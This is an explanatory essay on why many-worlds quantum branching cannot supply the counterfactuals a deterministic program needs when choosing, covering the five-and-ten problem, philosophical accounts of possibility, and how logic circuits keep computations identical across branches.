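# Why physical branching cannot supply counterfactuals for a deterministic program's choices

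## A program with one possible output

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something false were true. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, relies on counterfactuals because an agent that compares several actions will carry out only one of them. It is hard to say what this comparison means when the agent is a deterministic program, whose code and input together fix its output. The program can produce only one result on a given input, so every other action it compared was, in some sense, never going to happen.

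Program A can take either a 5 dollar bill or a 10 dollar bill. It ranks outcomes only by how much money it ends up with, and it can read its own source code. Obviously it should take the 10. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this "five-and-ten problem" to show how hard it is to write a general procedure that reliably reaches the obvious answer. One natural-looking design searches for proofs about what each action leads to, but it can prove that taking the 10 would yield nothing, and so take the 5.

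Suppose A is better built than that and returns "10". Then "if A took the 5, it would have 5 dollars" is a counterfactual, and A must have relied on it or an equivalent. Otherwise, nothing in its reasoning would have favored the 10 over the 5.

### Determinism in programs and in physics

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, which may make people doubt that modern programs are deterministic. Some of the variation is deliberate, since the software picks each next word at random from a probability distribution. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely word, yet the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers.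 The order matters because computer arithmetic rounds at each step. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1.

If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it returns identical answers. The answers seemed random because they depended on an input that the individual user could not see. Engineers can also remove the dependence on batch size by fixing the order of addition, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building this into a widely used engine for running language models.

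For program A, "input" has to cover everything that reaches the computation: the offer, the copy of the source code that A reads, and whatever is already in memory. If A consulted a physical source of random numbers, the number it received would be input too. With all of that input held fixed, A has only one possible output.

Determinism in physics is a different property, although people often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a deterministic world as one where, given the way things are at some time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. "The way things are" has to mean the whole world, or at least an enormous region of it. In the entry's example, a woman called Mary stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star catches her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she would do, because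 the starlight had not yet arrived. Determinism in Program A requires much less. Its code and input settle the output, so distant starlight is relevant only if it somehow gets into the input.

The two kinds of determinism also have different sources. Natural law fixes what a physical system does next, whereas the output of A's code on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 7 times 8 being 56. If the laws of nature involved real chance, A's code would still define one output for each input, and the chance would affect only whether a particular machine computed it. A deterministic universe could also contain a faulty computer that ran A's code wrongly every time. So neither kind of determinism implies the other, and adding chance to the physics does not by itself give the program a second possible output.

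Neither kind of determinism amounts to predictability. According to the Stanford entry, a physical world could follow exact laws even if no finite creature inside it had the computing power to predict it. Similarly, A's output can be settled before anyone, including A, has worked out what it is, so A still has a reason to deliberate.

### What an agent could do, and what would follow

The textbook way to choose is to list the available actions, work out how good the result of each would be, and take the best. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that the first two steps are a problem for a deterministic program embedded in a deterministic environment. The program will select exactly one action, so it is unclear which actions it "could" have taken, or what the world would be like if a deterministic part of it did something it doesn't do. For A, we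 want to say that it could take the 5 or the 10 and would end up with that many dollars, but it is hard to say what makes those answers correct.

Computer scientists have long had a workable account of "could". In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They modelled the world as a set of simple machines, or automata, that send signals to one another. To find out what one automaton can do, they cut its outgoing wires, replace its signals with signals from outside, and see what the rest of the system can be made to reach.

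Their worked example has three automata, each holding a number that starts at 0. Automaton 1 sends a signal of 2 on the first step and 1 on every step after that. Automaton 2 adds what it receives to its total, which runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and never equals 1. If we cut the wire from automaton 1 and send a 1 down it by hand, automaton 2 goes to 1. So automaton 1 *can* put automaton 2 in state 1, even though it never will. Automaton 3 cannot, whatever signals it sends, because automaton 2 still receives the opening 2 from automaton 1 and skips 1. These results are definite, and none of them requires any automaton to break its rules in the real, uncut system.

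Yudkowsky reached a similar view by considering planning software in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal, and it must label its basic actions as available before it has determined which ones it will pick, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. On this view, "could" is a label inside the search. It can then be true both that a man could jump off a cliff, in the sense that his planning treats jumping as an option, and that it is physically impossible that he will, because his brain is built never to choose it.

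McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, expressed the same idea as two logical rules. One part of the program lists the result of each action without specifying which action occurs. The other part picks the result the agent prefers. His character "greedy John" can perform one action that leaves him with 2 million dollars or another that leaves him with 1 million. Because John prefers to be wealthier, the rules imply that he performs the first. McCarthy notes that the results the agent compares are approximate situations, described only in as much detail as the decision needs, rather than full states of the world. A physically possible history, by contrast, specifies the state of every particle.

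A program can act well without comparing options. McCarthy notes that a noughts-and-crosses program could look up each position in a table and play exactly as a program that searches ahead would. A one-line program that prints "10" would likewise do fine in A's situation. But whoever filled in the table had to compare the options. The programmer therefore needed counterfactuals, and the program will need them too when it meets a case that nobody foresaw.

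"Could" is fairly easy to handle if we treat it as a label or as the result of cutting a wire. Most of the difficulty is in "would", and Soares and Fallenstein set the list of actions aside to concentrate on it. Elementary logic doesn't help, because it counts "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, in a passage Salamon quotes in *Decision theory* (2009), the philosopher Nelson Goodman considered a piece of butter that had been eaten the day before and never heated. Under this rule, "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true. Likewise, a program that never takes the 5 could correctly conclude that taking the 5 would make it a millionaire, or that taking it would ruin it. The program needs some other way to tell which conditionals it should rely on.

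### Standing inside the environment

For some agents, it is straightforward to define what would happen if they chose differently. Demski and Garrabrant describe a player, Alexei, sitting in front of a video game. The game takes his button presses as input and outputs pictures, so it is a function of what he does. A function has a value for every input, so if Alexei knows which game it is, he can work out the result of any sequence of presses, including those he will never make. He is not part of the game, and he cannot deduce from his knowledge of it which buttons he will press.

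Much of the standard theory describes agents like Alexei. The clearest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she reasons about and is trying to improve, she is made of the same stuff, and others can predict her. Her choice is a fact about her environment, so a complete description of that environment would already include it and leave no place to insert a different one. Program A is in the same position. It can read its own source code, another computer may be running the same code, and whoever offers the two bills may have studied that code beforehand.

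This is easy to miss because anyone discussing the example views it from outside, as Alexei does. In the web version of the same work, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked) observes that people first state the problem, then plug in an agent, and try another if the first does badly. By then they have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it, which is most of the task. A can't start from that division, because the world it reasons about already contains A.

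### Conditioning on something certain not to happen

The obvious way for an agent that thinks in probabilities to score an action is with conditional probability. The agent supposes that the action happens, updates on this as it would on any other news, and works out how good it then expects the world to be. Decision theorists call this evidential decision theory.

Let B be the statement that A takes the 5, and let O be the outcome that A ends up with 5 dollars. The definition is

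P(O given B) = P(O and B) / P(B).

The formula works well while A is unsure what it will do. If A gives itself a 20 per cent chance of taking the 5, and is sure that taking the 5 yields 5 dollars, then P(O and B) and P(B) are both 0.2 and the ratio is correctly 1. But if A reads its source code and works out that it will take the 10, P(B) drops to 0. P(O and B) cannot exceed P(B), so it is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0.

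This leaves the 5 with no score, rather than a low one. Any number multiplied by zero gives zero, so the definition is equally compatible with the 5 leading to 5 dollars, to nothing, or to a fortune. An agent that was certain of taking the 5 would likewise have no score for the 10, and in that case money would be at stake.

In the standard Bayesian setting, A is certain of its action because the theory idealises agents as logically omniscient, meaning that they give probability 1 to every logical truth. What A's code returns on A's input is a logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian that knows its own code and input knows its action before it deliberates. No real program is omniscient in this way. While A is still running, it does not yet know its output. Yudkowsky's planner depends on that ignorance, and some of the best answers to the whole puzzle start from it. But MIRI's view is that giving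 up omniscience does not remove the difficulty. The proof-searching program that takes the 5 is not omniscient, and it still goes wrong. A little doubt turns 0/0 into a proper number, but that number may correspond to the wrong situation. If A would take the 5 only when its circuits had failed, then conditioning on the 5 brings in everything else that goes with failed circuits.

MIRI uses the case as a diagnostic and does not expect future machines to fail because they have deduced their own next move. A theory of choice has left something out if it breaks down when everything is known and the task is to pick the larger sum. People seem to manage this task. Someone who knows they will take the 10 may find the alternative absurd, but they still see that taking the 5 would be worse, and they take the 10. Nobody can fully explain what they are doing when they see that.

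### Where the missing alternatives might come from

There are three main places to look for the missing facts.

A physical counterfactual uses what happens in another physically possible state or history, where A takes the 5, to determine what would happen here if A took the 5. The separate branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics are the most literal candidates for such histories. If the laws are deterministic, a different choice seems to require either a broken law or different initial conditions for the universe. The philosopher Schwarz discusses this dilemma in connection with a 2023 theory by Gallow.

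A causal counterfactual sets one variable in a causal model and leaves everything that variable doesn't affect unchanged. For A, we cut the links between "which bill A takes" and its causes, much as McCarthy and Hayes cut a wire. We then set the variable to "the 5" and calculate how much money A gets.

A logical counterfactual has an "if" clause that contradicts a mathematical fact, such as what a given program returns. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) favour supposing that the algorithm itself has a different output, so that the output of every machine running the same code changes too.

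The physical account is attractive because, if physics contained the alternatives, they would exist whether or not anyone modelled them, and "what would happen if A took the 5" would be a question about real or at least possible events. The other two accounts lack this attraction, since a causal model is something a person draws, and it is hard to picture events happening inside a contradiction in arithmetic. Can physical alternatives alone supply the "could" and the "would"? The "could" requires, for each bill, a physically possible history in which A takes it. The "would" also requires that what happens in that history be what A ought to expect from taking that bill. "Alone" means that we can't use a causal model, or a supposition about mathematics, to decide which histories count.

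If A is a deterministic program whose code returns "10" on this input, then any history in which the machine returns "5" must differ from ours in the code, in the input, or in whether the machine ran the code correctly. A defender of the physical account has to explain why a history with one of those differences is still about A's choice. McCarthy and Hayes admit in a footnote that their assumptions fit badly with quantum mechanics, but they set the matter aside, holding that common sense can settle how to act without consulting modern physics. They don't argue for that view there, and anyone who finds A's alternatives in quantum branches has to reject it.

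## The case for finding the alternatives in quantum branches

According to many-worlds quantum mechanics, the physical world contains many branches, each a real course of events. If A takes the 10 in this branch and the 5 in another, then the option A considered and rejected physically happens.

### How one quantum state divides

Every physical system has a quantum state, and that state can be a sum of states that seem to exclude one another. Physicists call such a sum a superposition. Anyone who measures an electron's spin along a given direction finds it either "up" or "down", but before the measurement its state can be

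a |up⟩ + b |down⟩.

The complex numbers a and b are amplitudes. Their squared sizes, |a|² and |b|², add up to 1 and give the probabilities of the two results.

As long as nobody measures it, the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation is deterministic. It is also linear, which means that each term in a sum evolves just as it would on its own. Suppose a detector shows "up" when it meets an up electron and "down" when it meets a down electron. By linearity, an electron in a superposition must then produce

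a |up⟩ |detector shows up⟩ + b |down⟩ |detector shows down⟩.

The detector is now in a superposition too, yet nobody has ever seen a detector show both results. The usual textbook answer is that measurement collapses the state onto one term. This suspends the Schrödinger equation during measurement without defining precisely what counts as a measurement. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed keeping the equation and reading the superposition as a description of two detectors, each with one definite result.

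This raises the question of why we never notice the other detector. Butterfield (2026), in *The Multiverse*, explains it with the double-slit experiment. Electrons fired one at a time at a barrier with two slits gradually build up a pattern of alternating bands on a screen. If each electron had simply gone through one slit or the other, the screen would show two humps. Write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the parts of the electron's wave that come from the two slits. The probability of landing at a given point is proportional to

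|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + 2 Re(ψ₁*ψ₂).

The first two terms on the right give the humps, and the last, the interference term, gives the bands. If air enters the chamber, its molecules bounce off the electron differently depending on which slit the electron went through, so they carry away a record of its path. The more clearly the two possible records differ, the smaller the interference term becomes, and after many collisions only the humps remain. This process is called decoherence. Experimenters can hold it off for an electron by pumping out nearly all the air, but nobody can shield a cat or an ordinary computer that well.

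Branches are the parts of the quantum state that decoherence has separated. If |a|² is 0.9, the branch where the detector shows "up" has a branch weight of 0.9, which serves as a probability. The weight isn't a count of branches, because decoherence is gradual and doesn't produce an exact number of them.

The state as a whole never changes at random, yet one past leads to many futures without breaking any law. This seems to be just what A's alternatives need. Many physicists and philosophers, including Butterfield, reject the theory, partly because there are rival solutions to the measurement problem and partly because a future theory of quantum gravity may have no such branches. But we can assume for the sake of argument that it is true.

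### Possible worlds as branches

Philosophers often explain possibility as truth in at least one possible world. David Lewis held that all possible worlds are as real as ours. He thought the word "actual" works like "here" and refers to the world the speaker lives in.

Wilson (2020), in *The Nature of Contingency*, keeps much of this framework but takes the worlds from physics. Schoonen (2024), in *What Everett Couldn't Know*, quotes Wilson's central thesis: "To be a metaphysically possible world is to be an Everett world". On this view, every branch is a possible world, and there are no others. A fact is contingent if it holds in some branches and fails in others. Wilson calls this view quantum modal realism, and holds that quantum physics has revealed the nature of contingency as electromagnetism revealed the nature of light.

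Wilson holds that nothing outside the branches is possible. Schoonen reports that his reason is partly simplicity, since otherwise there would be two fundamentally different kinds of possibility. The view could also explain how we know what is possible, because a physicist who discovers that some outcome has a non-zero chance has discovered a possibility. Lewis's worlds, by contrast, have no causal or explanatory connection with ours, so it is a mystery how anyone could find out about them.

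Wilson thinks that worlds run in parallel and don't literally split. In an interview with Marshall, *multiverses and sleeping beauty*, he prefers to compare them to strands of spaghetti lying side by side in a packet, rather than to the limbs of a tree, which share a trunk. Two worlds can match perfectly up to some moment and differ afterwards, but each is a complete history with its own inhabitants. Someone who wonders what will happen next is wondering which of these worlds they are in. So "A could take the 5" has to mean something like "in another world that has matched ours so far, a program just like A goes on to take the 5", rather than that this very A has two futures.

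Wilson intends the theory to cover counterfactuals as well. The description of his podcast interview, *Taking Chance Seriously*, gives two examples of claims he takes to be objectively true or false: that "either candidate could win", and that if the physicist Leo Szilard hadn't caught Spanish flu, nobody would have invented the atom bomb. Butterfield explains how the second kind of claim would work. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had proposed that a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which its "if" part holds. On Wilson's theory, branches take the place of possible worlds. "If Butterfield were in Rome in August 2024, he would be on holiday" is true if he is on holiday in the branches most like ours in which he is in Rome that month.

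On the strongest version of the physical account, A could take the 5 if there is a branch where it does. Taking the 5 would leave A with 5 dollars if A has 5 dollars in the most similar of those branches. A physical account is attractive because both claims are about real events.

However, Wilson's version of Lewis's theory, like the original, needs a ranking of worlds by similarity. How closely two branches resemble each other in a given respect is a physical fact, but the quantum state doesn't settle which respects matter most for the ranking.

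### What becomes impossible

Most of Wilson's critics complain that he leaves too little contingent. Branches all come from one universal quantum state, so they can't differ over what that state is. Butterfield objects that the state of the whole cosmos, and the forces in it, could then not have been otherwise. He argues that Wilson may be unable to account even for "I might have had more children", if it requires the cosmos to have contained different large-scale objects. Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, makes a similar point about the initial state, which the usual laws of many-worlds quantum mechanics leave open. Chen suggests fixing this by adopting laws that allow only one initial state, so that there is no contingency about it for Wilson's account to leave out.

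Harding (2021), in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and the Metaphysics of Modality*, found two problems in Wilson's earlier papers. Their account makes various seemingly contingent claims non-contingent, and it gives the wrong truth values to claims about how many branches there might have been. The second problem also affects some attempts to derive quantum probabilities from decision theory, because they rely on claims of that sort. Harding proposes changes to the underlying metaphysics to fix both problems.

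Others think Wilson has misdescribed the branches. In *The End of Time?* (2001), Butterfield had already argued that they are aspects of the single actual world, since the actual quantum state determines them. Arroyo (2021), in *Making new tools from the Toolbox of metaphysics*, quotes David Papineau to the same effect, adding that the branches "by no means include all possibilities". Le Bihan, in a review of *The Nature of Contingency*, is more sympathetic and would go further than Wilson. He sees no need to call the universal state necessary and thinks it could have no modal status, with necessity and contingency both emerging at the level of the branches.

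Someone who only wants alternatives for A can accept most of this. A isn't choosing the initial state of the universe, and it hardly matters for A's purposes whether we call a branch "possible" or "another part of what is actual", as long as somebody in that branch takes the 5.

In reply to such complaints, Wilson tells Marshall that we can conceive of different laws of nature, but that this doesn't make them possible. Physicists can still think about necessarily false hypotheses, just as mathematicians do. This is reasonable for physics, but it causes trouble for a program's choices. "A's code returns '5' on this input" is a mathematical falsehood, so by Wilson's own standard we can think about it, but it could not have been true. Because it is false in every branch, the branches can't help an agent that needs to reason carefully from that supposition.

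Schoonen's objection is about how we know what is possible. Hugh, on his way to post a card, needs to know whether he can cross a busy road before a car arrives, and whether he will reach the mailbox in time if he goes left. He answers by imagining the crossing or remembering last week's walk, without doing any quantum mechanics. Schoonen sees no reason to think that imagination or memory tracks which branches there are, so if possibilities are branches, it is hard to explain why Hugh is so often right.

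A is in Hugh's position. It compares 5 dollars with 10 without using any information about branches. Wilson could answer that people knew plenty about water before anyone knew it was H₂O, and that a theory of what possibilities are needn't describe how people ordinarily detect them. Both points are fair, but people were interacting with H₂O whenever they interacted with water, whereas A doesn't interact with the branches in which it takes the 5.

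### Alice's tea

Wilson's examples are elections and atom bombs, while Stoica (2022), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, writes about choice. The physicist Nicolas Gisin had objected that if all our possible choices happen, we aren't free. Stoica replies that things either exist or don't, and physics has no intermediate status for the merely possible. On this view, if free choice requires alternatives, they must be real, and many-worlds quantum mechanics makes them real.

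In Stoica's example, Alice is deciding between coffee and tea, and would like both. If her decision depends on quantum events in her brain, the result is

a |Alice wants coffee⟩ |Alice drinks coffee⟩ + b |Alice wants tea⟩ |Alice drinks tea⟩.

In each branch Alice drinks what she wants, and nothing in her past contradicts her choice. Stoica thinks this gives her more freedom than a single world would. He adds that in many-worlds quantum mechanics, only choices that can evolve from the initial state happen, not every imaginable one. If Alice wants coffee and doesn't want tea, then b = 0 and there is no branch where she has tea.

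Quantum branches work least well as a source of alternatives where A needs them most. A ranks outcomes by money, and 10 is more than 5, so A resembles the Alice who wants only coffee. The branch where it takes the 5 has an amplitude of zero, or close to zero if we allow for faulty hardware. Branching therefore supplies many real alternatives when an agent is torn, but few or none when one option is plainly worse. Yet the agent must know what the worse option would lead to in order to recognize that it is worse.

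Treating the tea branch as Alice's alternative raises another difficulty, because the Alice in that branch wants tea. The two branches differ in her preferences as well as her drink, so we can learn from the tea branch what happens when someone who wants tea gets it, but not what would happen if the coffee-loving Alice had tea with her preferences unchanged.

### The exchange of 2009

The same disagreement arose in the comments on Salamon's *Decision theory*, a post about using causal diagrams to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently. One commenter thought Salamon had made the problem sound harder than it is. The commenter wrote that agents don't have to consider impossible events, because all the actions they consider are possible from their point of view while they don't yet know what they will do.

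One reply was that all but one of the actions are "in fact, logically impossible". Someone else distinguished two kinds of possibility. An action is *epistemically* possible if the agent can't rule it out, and *metaphysically* possible if it really could happen. A person who hasn't done the multiplication can't rule out that 7 times 8 is 54, but the product couldn't have been 54.

A defender of the open options then appealed to quantum mechanics. If the world branches, a single state before the decision leads to several worlds afterwards, with different decisions in them. So the actions are possible in both senses. On this view, the idea that only one future can follow from the present is left over from physics before quantum theory.

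The opponents accepted the branching but denied that it helped. They were working with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should treat its choice as the output of an abstract computation. On that theory, versions of you that did different things must have been computing different things. The defender pointed out that the world can also split a millisecond before the decision, or halfway through it. The opponents replied that this makes no difference. A quantum coin flip can leave a cat dead in one branch and alive in another, but they said a decision is different because someone who gets 5 is no longer calculating 1 + 1, whichever branch they are in.

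One commenter then suggested that a computer's working state stays almost the same across branches, even though its microstate, the exact state of all its particles, does not. The defender replied that tiny fluctuations can grow into large differences, and that some computers contain devices that amplify physical noise to generate random numbers. How closely the working state matches across branches is an engineering question, but answering it would not end the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what has to stay the same for a branch to be about A's choice at all.

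### The argument, premise by premise

The case against branches can be set out as follows.

1. A branch can tell us what would happen if A took the 5 only if the same program runs there on the same input, its output is "5", and what follows is what choosing the 5 would bring about.
2. A's code and input fix its output as a matter of mathematics, and mathematics doesn't vary from branch to branch.
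3. On this input, the output is "10".
4. So wherever the machine returns "5", it has different code or different input, or it has run the code wrongly.
5. So no branch meets the whole condition, and branches alone can't supply the counterfactual.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Nobody disputes the output, so the defender of branching in the 2009 exchange has to deny that "the same program" means "the same computation, correctly carried out". For this commenter the agent is a physical system, and one physical system can lead to both outcomes. That is a good way to identify machines, and perhaps the natural way to identify people, whose code nobody has written down. But A's deliberation about what to output is a computation. If stray radiation makes its machine print "5", A did not select that output by deliberating and could not have been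 aiming at it.

Stoica's treatment of Alice relaxes a different part of the condition. A branch can count as one of her alternatives even if she wants something different in it, as long as it develops from the same past. This makes sense if the aim is to show that Alice is free, but it is less useful to an agent with settled preferences that is trying to find out where each option leads.

Wilson can reject the first premise. The Lewis–Stalnaker approach requires only the most similar branches where A takes the 5, and the program need not have run correctly in them, so a branch with a hardware fault would be eligible. But then the requirement about consequences is hard to meet, because whatever follows in that branch results from both taking the 5 and having a damaged machine. To get the right answer, we would have to know which consequences to ignore, and the quantum state doesn't contain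 that information.

It might also turn out that A takes the 5 in no branch, which would make taking the 5 impossible on this proposal. On standard versions of the Lewis–Stalnaker theory, every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true. Every claim about what taking the 5 would lead to would then be true, which is the same problem as in Goodman's butter example.

The commenter who started the exchange can accept the whole argument and still see no problem, because if an agent's uncertainty is enough to make its options open, the agent never needed a branch in which the other option happens. The opponents also accepted the conclusion, but they inferred that the agent should suppose the computation itself had come out differently, so their alternatives don't come from physics either.

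### A world without branches

A different argument concerns how A would fare in a world without branches. The mathematician John Conway invented one, called the Game of Life. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead. Each pattern therefore has exactly one successor.

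The grid can hold a computer made of live and dead cells, so it could hold one that runs A's code, next to two patterns that serve as the 5 and the 10. Using a standard technique for self-reference, the computer could even store a compressed but exact description of the entire grid, including itself.

In this world A faces the same choice with the same code and the same reasons, so it should still take the 10. If the truth about what taking the 5 would lead to had to come from another branch, there would be no such truth here, and A would have no grounds for preferring the 10. A clearly does have grounds, so they must come from somewhere else.

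Programs in the Game of Life can be better or worse even though what each will get is settled from the first step. One that takes the 10 ends up with twice as much as one that takes the 5, so anybody writing a program to place on the grid would have a reason to write the first. A theory of choice can say what is good about that program without assuming that any particular program could have run differently. This is a reply to the objection that nobody really chooses anything in the Game of Life, and that a theory of choice can't increase what A will get, whereas an agent with open futures can steer towards the better ones.

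Wilson would say the Game of Life isn't a possible world, because he thinks the laws of our world hold in every possible world. But anyone can run the grid on a laptop, and if he is right, laptops exist in a branching world. So he could say the simulated A has physical alternatives in the branches where the laptop makes a mistake. It would be strange for A's reasons to depend on those mistakes, since the laptop isn't part of the grid and a more reliable one wouldn't make the 10 less worth taking.

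The argument doesn't rule out that counterfactuals rest on branches in worlds that have them and on something else in worlds that don't. This position is consistent, but it gives two explanations for a single piece of reasoning. A runs the same code on the same input in both worlds and makes the same comparison between the bills. Whatever makes that comparison correct on the grid is also present in our world, so we don't need branches to explain why it is correct here.

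## Why a working computer gives the same answer across branches

One commenter in the 2009 exchange thought that a computer's working state hardly varies across branches, even though its microstate, or exact physical state, does. The working state is a macrostate, which many microstates share. For instance, a memory cell can hold a 1 with its electrons in many different positions. If the commenter was right, nearly all the branches that begin when A receives its offer contain a machine that prints "10" a second later. This depends on how engineers build computers and how often the machines fail.

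The microstate varies across branches. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) describes branching at ordinary temperatures as "enormous, rapid, and ubiquitous", because colliding particles constantly produce it. A computer chip is a warm solid surrounded by air, so a second of A's deliberation involves an immense amount of branching, almost none of it related to the two bills.

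### How a circuit removes noise

A chip represents bits as voltages, say 0 volts for 0 and 1 volt for 1. No real wire stays at exactly those values, because electrons move randomly, neighbouring wires interfere and the supply voltage fluctuates. Designers therefore use ranges, so that anything below 0.3 volts might count as 0 and anything above 0.7 as 1. A clock gives the voltages time to settle before the circuit reads them.

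Each gate also reduces noise in the signal. The simplest gate, the inverter, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It connects its output to the power supply when its input is low, and to ground when its input is high. If noise has raised a 0 to 0.1 volts, the input is still low enough to connect the output almost fully to the supply, and the output might be 0.99 volts instead of 1. A second inverter turns that into about 0.001 volts, a hundredth of the original error.

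Engineers describe this with the gain, g, which is how far the output moves for each millivolt of movement in the input. After n gates, an initial error δ has become roughly

|g|ⁿ δ.

Near either end of the voltage range, |g| is well below 1 (0.1 in the example), so errors shrink at each gate. In the middle of the range, |g| is well above 1, which pushes an in-between voltage towards one end or the other. Every gate also adds a little noise, but the gates after it shrink that too.

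The random motion of electrons is tiny compared with these margins. It typically shifts the voltage on a wire by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance (the charge the wire stores per volt). For a capacitance of one femtofarad at room temperature, the shift is about 2 millivolts. Crossing a margin of 300 millivolts would take a fluctuation 150 times the typical size, which is so improbable that we should never expect to see one in any computer. Most actual errors come from manufacturing defects and from stray particles hitting the chip.

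Main memory also relies on large numbers. Each bit is stored as a charge of tens of thousands of electrons in a capacitor. A particular electron may leak away in one branch and stay in another. But if 40,000 electrons each had an independent chance of leaking, the number left would typically vary by at most 100, or a quarter of one per cent of the total. The chip also reads and rewrites every cell many times a second, which restores the charge.

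A particle strike can still flip a bit. Error-correcting memory deals with this by storing extra bits, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data. Each extra bit records whether a particular set of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one, and the hardware flips it back. If two flip, the checks show only that there is an error, and the machine normally stops instead of continuing with bad data.

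Deutsch (2001), in *The Structure of the Multiverse*, describes the result in terms of bits alone. If b(t) is the whole string of bits after step t, then

b(t + 1) = f(b(t)),

where the circuit fixes the function f. What the electrons do partway through a step makes no difference. Deutsch imagines twelve identical computers working on four different inputs, in groups of five, four, two and one. Each group stays together for the whole computation, since machines with the same bits at one step have the same bits at the next. Deutsch's computers are reversible, so the groups can't merge either. Ordinary gates sometimes give the same output for different inputs, which would let groups merge but still not split. So if A's machine worked perfectly, no amount of branching among its particles could separate copies of A that had started with the same bits.

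### Factoring a number while the world branches

Suppose a computer is looking for the factors of 8,388,607, which is 2²³ − 1. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* explains a fast way to test whether 47 is one of them. (GIMPS is a volunteer project that searches for very large prime numbers of the form 2^P − 1.) The computer writes 23 in binary as 10111 and starts with the number 1. For each binary digit, it squares the current number, doubles the result if the digit is 1, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 47. This gives 2, 4, 32, 27 and 1. The final 1 is the remainder when 2²³ is divided by 47, so 47 divides 2²³ − 1. The other factor is 178,481.

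While the machine works this out, an air molecule bounces off its casing to the left in one branch and to the right in another, and electrons take different routes through the same transistor, but the machine still goes through 2, 4, 32, 27 and 1 in both branches. As with Alice's tea, only what can evolve from the initial state happens, and this machine keeps damping small disturbances. If the factors came out differently in a substantial share of the branches, an engineer would conclude that the machine was faulty.

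Restoration removes disturbances too small to flip a bit, but it can't correct a bit that has flipped, and that error can spoil everything calculated from it. Suppose a particle strike flips the last bit of 32, so that the machine now holds 33. The voltages are clean again a moment later, and the gates that follow process this 33 just as they would a correct one. The next two values are 16 and 42, and the machine wrongly reports that 47 isn't a factor.

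For years, GIMPS's main test required about P successive squarings, often many millions, each depending on the one before. About 1.5 per cent of the runs that reported no serious error still gave a wrong result. GIMPS caught these by repeating each run and comparing the last 64 bits of the final number. In 2018 it switched to another test with a built-in check devised by Robert Gerbicz, and it now estimates that a single run is more than 99.999 per cent reliable.

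### Why small fluctuations don't grow here

The defender of branching in the 2009 exchange objected that tiny fluctuations often grow into large differences. This is true of much of the world. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, lists three kinds of process that magnify microscopic superpositions enough to cause branching: deliberate experiments, natural events such as radiation mutating a cell, and chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. The weather is chaotic, so different branches have different weather.

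Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, work out how fast this happens for billiard balls. Let Δb be the initial quantum uncertainty in how squarely two balls will meet, r the radius of a ball, and l the distance it travels between collisions. After n collisions the uncertainty is

Δb (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ.

For balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the factor in brackets is about 70. The initial uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far smaller than an atom, but after eight collisions it is as big as a ball, so different balls collide next in different branches. In air and water, a single collision is enough for quantum uncertainty to change which molecules collide next.

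In both this formula and the one for gates, each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor, which is 70 for billiards and perhaps 0.1 for a chain of inverters. The objector was right that fluctuations often grow, but a logic gate is designed to shrink them.

Albrecht and Phillips imagine a computer engineered well enough to keep quantum fluctuations out of its steps, running a chaotic program that simulates a gas of billiard balls. The simulated balls scatter as wildly as real ones, but the program's starting digits determine their paths, so two runs from the same digits produce the same collisions. The program would amplify any difference in its digits between branches, but the digits are the same in every branch.

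Albrecht and Phillips add that quantum uncertainty does enter when somebody sets up the initial state. In A's case, the person offering the bills might speak a few milliseconds later in one branch than in another, and if A reads the clock, its input differs between the two.

Some hardware amplifies fluctuations on purpose. One way to generate random bits is to connect two inverters in a ring, so that each one's output is the other's input. The ring can settle with the first inverter at 0 and the second at 1, or the reverse. The circuit holds both inverters at the same middle voltage, where the gain is above 1, and then releases them. A tiny imbalance grows until the ring settles into one of the two states. Ordinary logic also uses inverters, but it passes through these middle voltages as quickly as it can.

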